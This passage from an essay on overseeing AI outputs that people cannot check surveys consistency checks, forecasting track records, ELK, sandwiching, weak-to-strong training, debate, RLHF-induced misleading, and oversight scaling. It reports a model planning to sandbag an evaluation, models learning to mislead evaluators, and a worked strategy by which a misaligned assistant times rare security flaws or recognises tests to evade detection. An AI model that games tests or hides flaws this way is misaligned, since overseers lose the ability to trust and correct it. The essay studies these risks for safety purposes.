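where the *x*'s are inputs and the *y*'s are the true answers. If the inputs stand in relation *P*, the true answers must stand in relation *Q*. People have to be able to recognise both relations, but they don't need to know any of the true answers. If the system's own answers don't stand in relation *Q*, at least one of them is wrong. This is a *consistency check*, a test of whether several outputs can all be right, made without knowing which answer is right.

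Suppose a system gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. The team can't win without getting through, so the forecasts can't both be right. Comparing them doesn't show whether the first is too high or the second too low.

Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays better than any human. Its results in games show how strong it is, but not which of its judgements are mistaken. Leela gives each position a value from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. The researchers compared values that ought to match in four situations:

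- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change who is winning.
- Playing the move that Leela considers best should hardly change the value either.
- If White and Black exchange their positions, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the position makes no difference.

The first three checks each used 400,000 positions from master-level games. The last check used 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns, because such positions are rare in master-level games.

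| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Colours exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

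Leela was consistent most of the time, but on about 180 of the 200,000 boards (0.09%), its values differed by more than a quarter of the whole scale. In the most striking examples, its estimates of the player's winning chances on two equivalent boards differed by up to 69 percentage points. With a gap that large, at least one estimate must have been off by 34.5 points or more, whatever the right figure was. In another position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now go for checkmate.

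Leela's low failure rate when the colours are exchanged may be due more to its design than to its judgement. Engines of this type usually represent the board from the perspective of the player to move, so the two positions are almost the same input.

When Leela examined eight times as many positions per evaluation (3,200 instead of 400), failures on recommended moves became only 3 to 6.6 times rarer. The rate of differences above 0.05, for example, fell from 19.5% to 6.5%. A program that repeatedly altered and recombined the boards with the largest differences found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did. A low failure rate on random positions therefore gives little assurance if someone is searching for failures, as KataGo's attackers did.

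Systems of similar strength can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues set up two versions of the engine Stockfish to score about evenly against Leela. In one, the value changed by more than 0.25 after 5.1% of recommended moves, and in the other after 1.6%. The more consistent version used an older method of judging positions but examined about 50 times as many positions.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

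Fluri and colleagues ran similar checks on language models that are now obsolete. The probabilities that something will and won't happen should add up to 100%. GPT-3.5's totals were off by more than 20 points on 52.6% of the pairs tested, and GPT-4's on 10.9%. GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule, which connects the probability of *A* given *B* with that of *B* given *A*. Its answers still broke the rule badly, by the researchers' threshold, in 58.8% of cases.

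They also asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to each of 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making the suspects' criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Lawyers may disagree about who should get bail, but hardly any would defend both decisions in such a pair.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the forecasting study to ten checks and put them on a common scale, based on the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning an election, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the named party wins. A trader who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models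 of the time, failed the check on opposite events for more than half the pairs of forecasts. A pair failed if it was at least about as inconsistent as giving the two parties probabilities that add up to 110%.

Paleka and colleagues then asked whether more consistent models were also more accurate. Violations of one check on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from forecasting websites, and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the check on opposite events, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent models were, if anything, less accurate. These figures come from a small number of models, and more capable models tend to do better on most tasks, which could explain the positive correlations. When the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy did not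 reliably improve.

Later results seem more favourable. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers did extremely well on two consistency measures, but those measures only check consistency across the possible outcomes of a single event, which is probably easier than staying consistent across separate questions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) likewise treats consistency within one chat as the weaker requirement. Training may also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes 2025 work in which training models on the outcomes of real events made them more consistent, even though they weren't trained for consistency.

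*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that a forecaster built from GPT-5.1 and a search engine still gave inconsistent probabilities. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as the opposite question or a more general one. The probabilities for a question and its opposite should add up to 100%. The average squared error on these pairs was 0.047, equivalent to every total being off by about 22 percentage points.

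Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions and revise the probabilities together. They compared it with simpler remedies:

| Method | Change in forecasting error | Change in violations where probabilities should add to 100% | Change in violations where one event implies another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
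| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The method in the last row removed every violation the researchers measured but made the forecasts worse. The trained model's gains came largely from the reasoning. Without it, the accuracy improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

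### Consistent and false

Consistency checks can prove that some answers are wrong, but not that any are right. A chess engine that gave every position the value 0 would be useless, yet it would pass all four of the checks on Leela because the values being compared would always match. Paleka and colleagues similarly note that a forecaster could pass several of their checks by answering 50% to every question.

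Their other checks would catch that forecaster, but no set of such checks can catch every inaccurate one. Suppose a forecaster imagines one possible future in complete detail and gives 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else. The facts of a possible future never contradict each other, so the forecasts will be perfectly consistent even if nothing the forecaster imagined comes true. With ten yes-or-no questions that don't constrain one another, 1,024 sets of answers are consistent and only one is true. A consistency check can rule out answers that could not all be true, but it can't identify the true set among those that remain.

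Passing can still be some evidence of accuracy. If accurate forecasters pass a set of checks 90% of the time and inaccurate ones 45% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2. But if developers train their systems to pass those same checks, both kinds may pass 90% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary keep inventing new checks that it expects the system to fail. Passing would then remain stronger evidence, although a dishonest system that kept track of its earlier answers could in principle pass those checks too. Like the compression test for music that sounds like static, the checks can detect order but not whether it is the right kind.

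### Claims that become easy to check

People cannot check some other claims today but will be able to check them easily later. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He called a statement *esoteric* if the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true, and *exoteric* if the novice can. It is hard to see how a novice could use the experts' past record, because a novice who could mark their answers would seem not to need them.

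Goldman's solution was that the same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example was the statement that there will be an eclipse of the Sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether this was true, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking up. A solar eclipse is visible from a given town on only about one day in a thousand, so an astronomer who names three dates correctly is almost certainly not guessing. The townspeople can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer knows something they don't.

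Likewise, an owner who couldn't have said which repair would work can tell afterwards whether it did. Goldman added that novices can also trust people whom a proven expert has trained or recommended.

He considered four other kinds of evidence (the experts' arguments, their agreement with other experts, their credentials and their interests) but thought that track records might be the best. Other philosophers have objected that it takes expertise to use track records well. A novice may not know whether the past questions were hard, or whether they resemble the new one. The objection is weaker when two experts answer the same questions, because the novice can then compare the experts without knowing how hard the questions were.

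### Scoring AI forecasters

AI forecasters are a convenient test of Goldman's idea, since nobody has to follow their reasoning to see how their forecasts turned out. A common measure is the Brier score,

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-Y_i)^2$$

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and *Y* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Here is an invented example with three questions:

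| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Happened | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 70% | Did not happen | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 20% | Did not happen | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The average is 0.18. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, and someone who was always certain and always right would score 0.

If an event's real chance is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of

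$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error. It is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The second term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove.

This division matters for a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, which the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed in the summer of 2026. They expect that AI will not be able to forecast geopolitical events much better than trained humans, because most of the remaining error is of the second kind. This claim is about whether superhuman performance is possible, and people can test it by comparing AI and human scores. According to Astral Codex Ten, the answer should be decisive within two years.

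Yuan and colleagues started with a forecaster that had a Brier score of 0.152, and their trained model improved this to 0.138. The 1,587 questions appeared between May and July 2026, after the models were trained. The researchers also restricted the search engine to news from before each question's release, to keep the models from reading about the outcome. GPT-5.1 was about a year old when the results came out, so newer models may do better.

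Astral Codex Ten concluded that the best AI and human forecasters were too close to tell apart. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions on a forecasting website, humans came first and second and an AI system made by the company Preseen came third. Part-way through the summer tournament, the same system was in 40th place, and only two humans and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

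With only fifty questions, a forecaster's score depends a lot on luck. Suppose each of fifty unrelated events has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% every time and another says 60%. The first is better, but the second will get the better Brier score about 22% of the time. It would take about 340 questions for the first forecaster's expected lead to reach two standard errors.

Company founders told Astral Codex Ten about bigger successes. One said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months of betting on Kalshi, a prediction market. If true, this is hard to attribute to luck, but the AI's speed may have mattered as much as its accuracy, because an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets every week. Goldman's advice about interests also applies here, since founders have reason to report their best results. He cited a study of research on new cancer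 drugs in which 38% of papers sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

### Forecasts that resolve too late or never

The blog Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of common colds in the United States will halve by 2040. One gave it a 7% chance and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Nobody can score these forecasts for more than a decade. Even then, scoring them may be difficult because, as one of the AI forecasters pointed out, the country doesn't routinely count colds.

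Until the question resolves, it is tempting to rely on the fact that the three answers agree. Goldman showed when this is a mistake. If one expert, X, believes a claim *H*, then learning that Y also believes it adds evidence only if

$$P(Y_H\mid X_H,\,H)>P(Y_H\mid X_H,\,\text{not }H)$$

where *X*ₕ and *Y*ₕ mean that X and Y believe *H*. In words, Y must be more likely to go along with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A guru's thousand followers add nothing, because they would repeat the guru's mistakes as faithfully as his truths. Two AI forecasters that learned from much the same text and read the same web pages may not be much more independent than that. Consistency checks are available immediately, and Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 of them for questions that resolve by 2028, but they have the limits of any consistency check.

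Some forecasts never resolve because of what people do with them. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail because of a forecast that he would commit another crime, nobody can find out whether he would have. Outcomes are known only for the suspects who were released, so nobody can count how many were jailed because of a wrong forecast. Forecasts about the effects of a policy that no government adopts have the same problem. In other cases, the forecast changes the outcome. A warning that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money and make the bank fail, while a warning of an attack may lead the police to prevent it. Scoring these forecasts by what happened would favour the first forecaster over the second, regardless of what either knew.

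Other forecasts can be checked only after the decision that depended on them. If an AI system predicts that a drug will cause no harm within 20 years, the patients who take it will find out whether that was true only when it is too late to refuse the drug. A long record of such forecasts would help later patients decide whether to trust the system. But AI companies replace their models so often that few people are likely to still be using one when its 20-year forecasts can be scored.

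## Inferring from cases we can check to cases we cannot

A hospital that can't wait 20 years to find out whether a forecast was right might test its AI system on cases its doctors can judge today and, if it does well, trust it with the cases they can't. People often reason this way, as when a driving examiner watches someone drive for less than an hour and then lets them drive for decades. But with AI systems, this reasoning can fail in a way that more tests of the same kind can't fix.

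Suppose the system answers 1,000 questions that the doctors can judge correctly, and it gets a perfect score. Two hypotheses would explain this:

- H1 (truth): The system gives the true answer to every question.
- H2 (approval): The system gives whatever answer its evaluators would accept.

When the doctors judge correctly, they accept the true answer and reject the others. A perfect score therefore has a probability of 100% under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 1 after a thousand questions, and more questions of this kind wouldn't change it. The test contains no questions that the doctors would get wrong, which are the only ones where the hypotheses make different predictions.

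The test still shows that the system rarely makes random mistakes on questions of this kind.

Adding questions that the doctors get wrong would help only if somebody knew the right answers. Otherwise, a truthful system would lose marks for disagreeing with the doctors, just as the system that found the ten hidden tumours lost marks for contradicting the radiologists' labels.

### Goodman's emeralds

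The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and people examine it before some future date, say 2050, or if it is blue and they don't examine it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds dug up in 2060 will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

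Goodman concluded that observations alone don't determine which pattern we should extend. He proposed extending "green" because people have long used it to make predictions and have not used "grue" this way.

This solution is less helpful for AI. "True" has a much longer record of use than "whatever these doctors would accept", but that is a fact about how people talk, and a trained network need not follow it. We also have no reason to expect grue emeralds, whereas developers often train systems for approval. For example, in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Finally, anyone can look at an emerald in 2060 to see whether it is green, but the doctors will never be able to check the answer to a question that stays beyond their reach.

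### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows how training might produce either kind of system. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted footage people would rate best.

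Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the plans only by the footage. But a plan that stops a thief can produce the same footage as one that tampers with the camera. A predictor that correctly predicts what the camera will show after tampering must somehow take the tampering into account. To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on simple situations in which people know the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

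Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond in that record and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the footage would believe and reports that. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. If the diamond is gone but the system has tampered with the camera in a way nobody could notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

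Mistakes in the training data favour the simulator. Suppose people mislabel 50 of 10,000 training questions because the footage misled them. The simulator reproduces all 50 mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the translator gets 99.5%.

More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than the system finds ways around them. They want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find a single plausible counterexample. Their argument therefore doesn't show that training would usually produce a human simulator. They say only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce.

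The researchers later offered prizes for solutions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example when the predictor's internal state changes. A reporter could earn this reward without being any more honest. The proposal seems promising because a human simulator needs only the footage from that state, but a reporter could also use the state as a source of random numbers, pick a possible situation that fits the footage, and describe that. If simulating a person is simpler than translating the predictor's calculations, so is this strategy, and favouring simple reporters wouldn't rule it out.

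*ARC's first technical report*, the center's announcement of the original work, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A diamond's location is an easy case, but the mapping would be much harder if the predictor relied on concepts that people don't have.

### Experiments in which somebody knows the answer

In a *stand-in experiment*, a weak judge evaluates a stronger performer on tasks whose answers the experimenters know but the judge doesn't. The experimenters can then distinguish correct answers from those the judge merely approves, and see what the performer does when the judge would accept a wrong answer.

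In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a version called *sandwiching*, in which a model's ability lies between that of novices and that of experts. For instance, people with no medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. Doctors would take part only at the end, to evaluate the novices' results. The novices could then change their method and try again until they had one they could trust without the doctors.

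Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. Their participants could chat with a model made by Anthropic but not retrain it, and ready-made answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too little time to read it.

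| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, individual participants closed 55% of the gap to the experts on the exam questions and 63% on the story questions. Some used simple consistency checks, asking about each possible answer separately and restarting the conversation each time. Others asked the model for a quotation, as a kind of certificate, and looked it up in the story.

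The participants were, however, overconfident. On 84 of the exam questions, the vote's answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of these answers were correct. About 16 were wrong, when there should have been about one. The participants sometimes believed the model's plausible but false claims, even though Anthropic had trained it to be helpful and nobody had told it to mislead them.

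Bowman and colleagues also told participants the right answer after each question, so they could learn which methods worked. People overseeing work that nobody can judge wouldn't have this feedback. The researchers also excluded one participant from each group for doing far better than the rest, because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Excluding them was reasonable, but it made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless.

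### Small models teaching large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human judge with a small language model. They first trained this supervisor on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. A much larger model, the student, trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for its performance. They measured success by

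$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student gets 70% right and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that always copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

The students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest student recovered a median of about 25% of the gap when it learned from the smallest supervisor. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradicted the supervisor. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but close to none with the smallest supervisors. The results were worst on the task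 most like training a chatbot, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%.

This experiment tests the approval hypothesis fairly directly, because a student that fitted it would reproduce its supervisor's errors. The students reproduced some of them. When the supervisor was much weaker than its students, the students' accuracy at predicting people's preferences often rose and then fell during training, because they were learning the supervisor's mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. The students therefore fitted neither hypothesis exactly.

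Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, since they learn from human writing, so they may copy human errors more easily than these student models copied a small model's errors. The students' original training data also probably contained similar questions and answers, whereas nobody has written down superhuman answers for a model to learn from.

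A first attempt to address the second problem used image classifiers. The student had learned from unlabelled pictures, and its supervisor was AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The student became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. This shows that a student can exceed its supervisor without having seen the answers beforehand, although people can easily label such pictures.

Later theory largely agrees with these experiments. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the main limits come from the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to be accurate on new examples, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and the student shouldn't train on the supervisor's labels for too long. People judging work beyond their ability would struggle to meet the supervisor's conditions. Bowman and colleagues' participants were badly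 overconfident even on questions from ordinary exams.

### Judges who have not read the story

Debate doesn't require either system to be truthful, because it relies on the competition between them to bring out the truth.

Researchers have tested this by letting the debaters read a story that the judge cannot see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters and judges to compare debate with *consultancy*, where the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and language-model judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

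*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, tested a wider range of tasks with language models as judges. Judges again did better with debate than with consultancy, but consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser is assigned the wrong answer so often. Kenton and colleagues would have counted it as strong evidence for debate if judges had done much better than they did on their own, or as well as judges who could read the text, but they found neither. Debate did have an advantage when the systems could choose which answer to defend, because the judge was less likely to reinforce the systems' mistakes than in consultancy.

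*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites Kenton and colleagues both for cases where weak judges succeed and for cases where they fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in a consultancy, because no second system is there to object. Most users are therefore in the arrangement that did worse in the experiments. The paper also notes that many of the human judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

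### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

In consultancy experiments, advisers defend wrong answers because researchers tell them to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether ordinary training for approval could lead models to do something similar when nobody intends it.

The researchers trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, one model learned from a program that predicted people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and another from a program that predicted how people judged arguments on this particular task. For programming, the researchers rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked code with a few simple tests. Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after this training and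 had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Task and training signal | Rise in share of outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

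The models hardly became more accurate, but the evaluators would have concluded from their own verdicts alone that training had improved all three. Wen and colleagues could detect this error because they had the correct answers and a much larger set of tests for the programs.

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%. The evaluators' first test exposed a fault in the untrained model's program, but they missed the faults in the trained model's. Overall, the evaluators took no less care with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

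The researchers also trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The damage therefore seems to come from rewarding what people accept, which supports the worry behind the approval hypothesis. But the models rewarded for acceptance may have become more persuasive without working out the right answers, so the result doesn't show that they withheld those answers, as the human simulator would. The models were also small by the standards of the time, and evaluators with an hour for each question might have caught many more errors.

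Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the model's incorrect programs from its internal activity. A similar method had been almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the new model, the method did little better than guessing. Success at detecting deception that researchers build in on purpose may therefore be weak evidence that a method can detect misleading behaviour that arises by accident.

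### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Most of these experiments compare only a few pairs of judges and performers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had many language models play four games against each other, in which one side tried to deceive or escape and the other tried to prevent it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role and compared these ratings with its general ability.

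| Game | The overseer's task | What happened as models became more capable | Estimated success with a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | Detection improved faster than deception | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the side that is right | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | Attackers improved faster than overseers | 10.0% |
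| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a story | Overseers improved, escaping AIs did not | 9.4% |

The last column gives the chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen model's general capability is 400 points higher than the first overseer's. The figure for debate is by far the highest, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates for all four games fall further as the gap grows.

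These estimates assume *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues calculate the best number of steps. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage in some game against opponents of equal ability, and every point of general ability adds one point in the game for both sides. A single step across a 400-point gap cancels the advantage, so oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds about 76% of the time, and both succeed about 58% of the time. With four steps, oversight succeeds only about 52% of the time because there are more chances to fail. If overseers have no advantage, a single step is best but succeeds only 9% of the time.

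Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, so the results may not carry over to deception that develops in training. The backdoors were often obvious to human readers, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than escaping. More capable attackers appeared to do better in the coding game because they produced working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no better hidden.

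Their measure of general ability is also a problem, because it may partly reflect skill at winning approval, which oversight is supposed to see through. The measure comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. When Wen and colleagues used preferences from the same site as one of their training signals, the resulting model became more convincing but hardly more accurate.

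### From the experiments to real cases

Suppose a method of oversight works in every stand-in experiment. An argument for relying on it when nobody can judge the work would be:

- P1. The gap between judge and performer in the experiments resembles the real gap.
- P2. The trend in the experiments continues as the gap grows.
- P3. The system behaves in real use as it does under test.
- C. The method will probably work on tasks that people cannot judge.

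P1 is doubtful because the judges in these experiments lack knowledge that other people have. They haven't read a story, or they have forgotten their chemistry, and somebody could explain the missing facts in a few minutes. If a system's reasons depend on concepts that no human has, such an explanation may not exist. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, calls this kind of problem a lack of external validity. His example is a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test. The test may work well for people, but a dog can't read it, so the score doesn't measure the dog's intelligence.

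Researchers can respond by varying the gap between judges and model. A method that works whether judges lack time, knowledge or ability is less likely to depend on one kind of weakness. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- and nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models, which would at least test a large gap in understanding between human judges and a machine. Chess could supply positions in which an engine uses ideas its judges don't have. But in every stand-in experiment, someone or something must supply the right answer, so no experiment can include a question that is beyond everyone. Better experiments can therefore reduce the leap from P1 but can't remove it.

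Some evidence already counts against P2, at least if the trend is meant to be favourable. For a given supervisor, the share of the gap that students recovered in chess fell as the students grew, and success in Engels and colleagues' games falls as the gap widens. A trend can also stop. Engels and colleagues' model of ability includes a level above which extra intelligence no longer helps with a task, and measurements below that level may not show where it is. Human overseers are a difficult case because they don't become more intelligent as models improve.

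Nested oversight is a natural reply, since people would only have to oversee systems slightly more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues tried something similar with chess puzzles, training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before. This recovered more of the performance gap than training the largest model directly on the smallest one's labels. They saw only small improvements on language tasks and none in predicting people's preferences. Long chains are also more likely to fail. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 60% of the time, and people may not notice which step failed.

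A trend is at least easy to test when a new model appears. Engels and colleagues could fit their curves to existing models, publish a forecast for the next one, and then run the games. Several correct forecasts would support P2 for somewhat larger gaps, but they would be weaker evidence about tasks of a different kind. Burden notes that the number of tests needed to cover a set of tasks rises exponentially with the number of ways the tasks can vary. If tasks vary in three ways, with ten settings for each, there are 1,000 combinations. If they vary in nine ways, there are a billion.

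### Systems that behave differently when tested

P3 can fail even when the test tasks are exactly like the real ones. From 2015, investigators found that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a machine can behave differently when tested without having desires or real understanding. This can also happen without a dishonest programmer. In one experiment, researchers tried to prevent digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves quickly by removing those that did so during test periods. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly during the tests and quickly the rest of the time.

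Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In one evaluation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read in the documentation that a high score in biology would prevent its release. It first planned to get some answers wrong, then reasoned that this was probably a test of its ethics and gave the correct answers. Its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would have done if it had not suspected a test.

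Kovařík and colleagues calculate how much tests can show, using the example of a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. A company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would insert security flaws into real code. The company releases the assistant only if no test reveals a flaw.

If a misaligned assistant inserted flaws at random in 1% of tasks, its chance of passing every test would be less than 1 in 20,000, so a pass would be strong evidence of safety. But if it could always recognise a test, it would behave well until its release and pass every test, as an aligned assistant would. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the company's estimate of the probability of misalignment should stay at 50%.

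Now suppose the assistant can't distinguish tests from real tasks, and chooses the rate of flaws that serves its goal best. If it never inserts a flaw, it achieves nothing. If it does so often, the company catches it. With a rate of *p*, its expected number of flaws in real code is

$$(1-p)^{1000}\times 10{,}000\,p$$

This is largest when *p* is 1/1,001. The assistant then has about a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it will insert about ten flaws in real use. A pass lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to about 27%.

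With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the assistant's best rate would be about one flaw in 10,000 tasks. It would still pass about 37% of the time, but would then insert only about one flaw. In this model, more tests limit the damage without making a misaligned assistant much easier to catch. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into such simple models, which leave out many things a real system could do.

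The company therefore has good reason to make its tests realistic, for example by using records of real requests. But realistic tests may not be enough if real use sometimes contains a sign that testers cannot fake. Imagine an assistant that misbehaves only after it sees the prime factors of a particular 600-digit number that nobody has yet factored. The assistant can recognise the factors but testers can't produce them, so it would pass any number of tests. It would also cause no harm until somebody factored the number. A more ordinary sign would also let it pass, provided that the sign was common in real use and never appeared in tests. Kovařík and colleagues show that a misaligned system can then do best by behaving perfectly whenever it sees no such sign, in which case testers learn nothing from additional tests.

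Examining a system's internal activity instead of its behaviour may not avoid the problem. Kovařík and colleagues think this kind of test may be harder to fool than an ordinary one, but a system could learn to defeat it too, and the method that Wen and colleagues tried failed without any deliberate deception. Kovařík and colleagues also consider it far from proven that testing is bound to fail with superintelligent systems and gives people a false sense of safety in the meantime. It is still an open question whether realistic tests will become easier to build or easier to see through as AI improves.

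Even if no system could ever recognise a test, P3 would not be enough to separate truth from approval. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that can write secure code, insert a flaw that the company can detect, or insert a flaw that the company has no chance of noticing. With the third option, a misaligned assistant would never need to write fully secure code and could behave identically in tests and in real use, and the company would see a perfect record in both.

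## What overseers of AI outputs can and cannot claim

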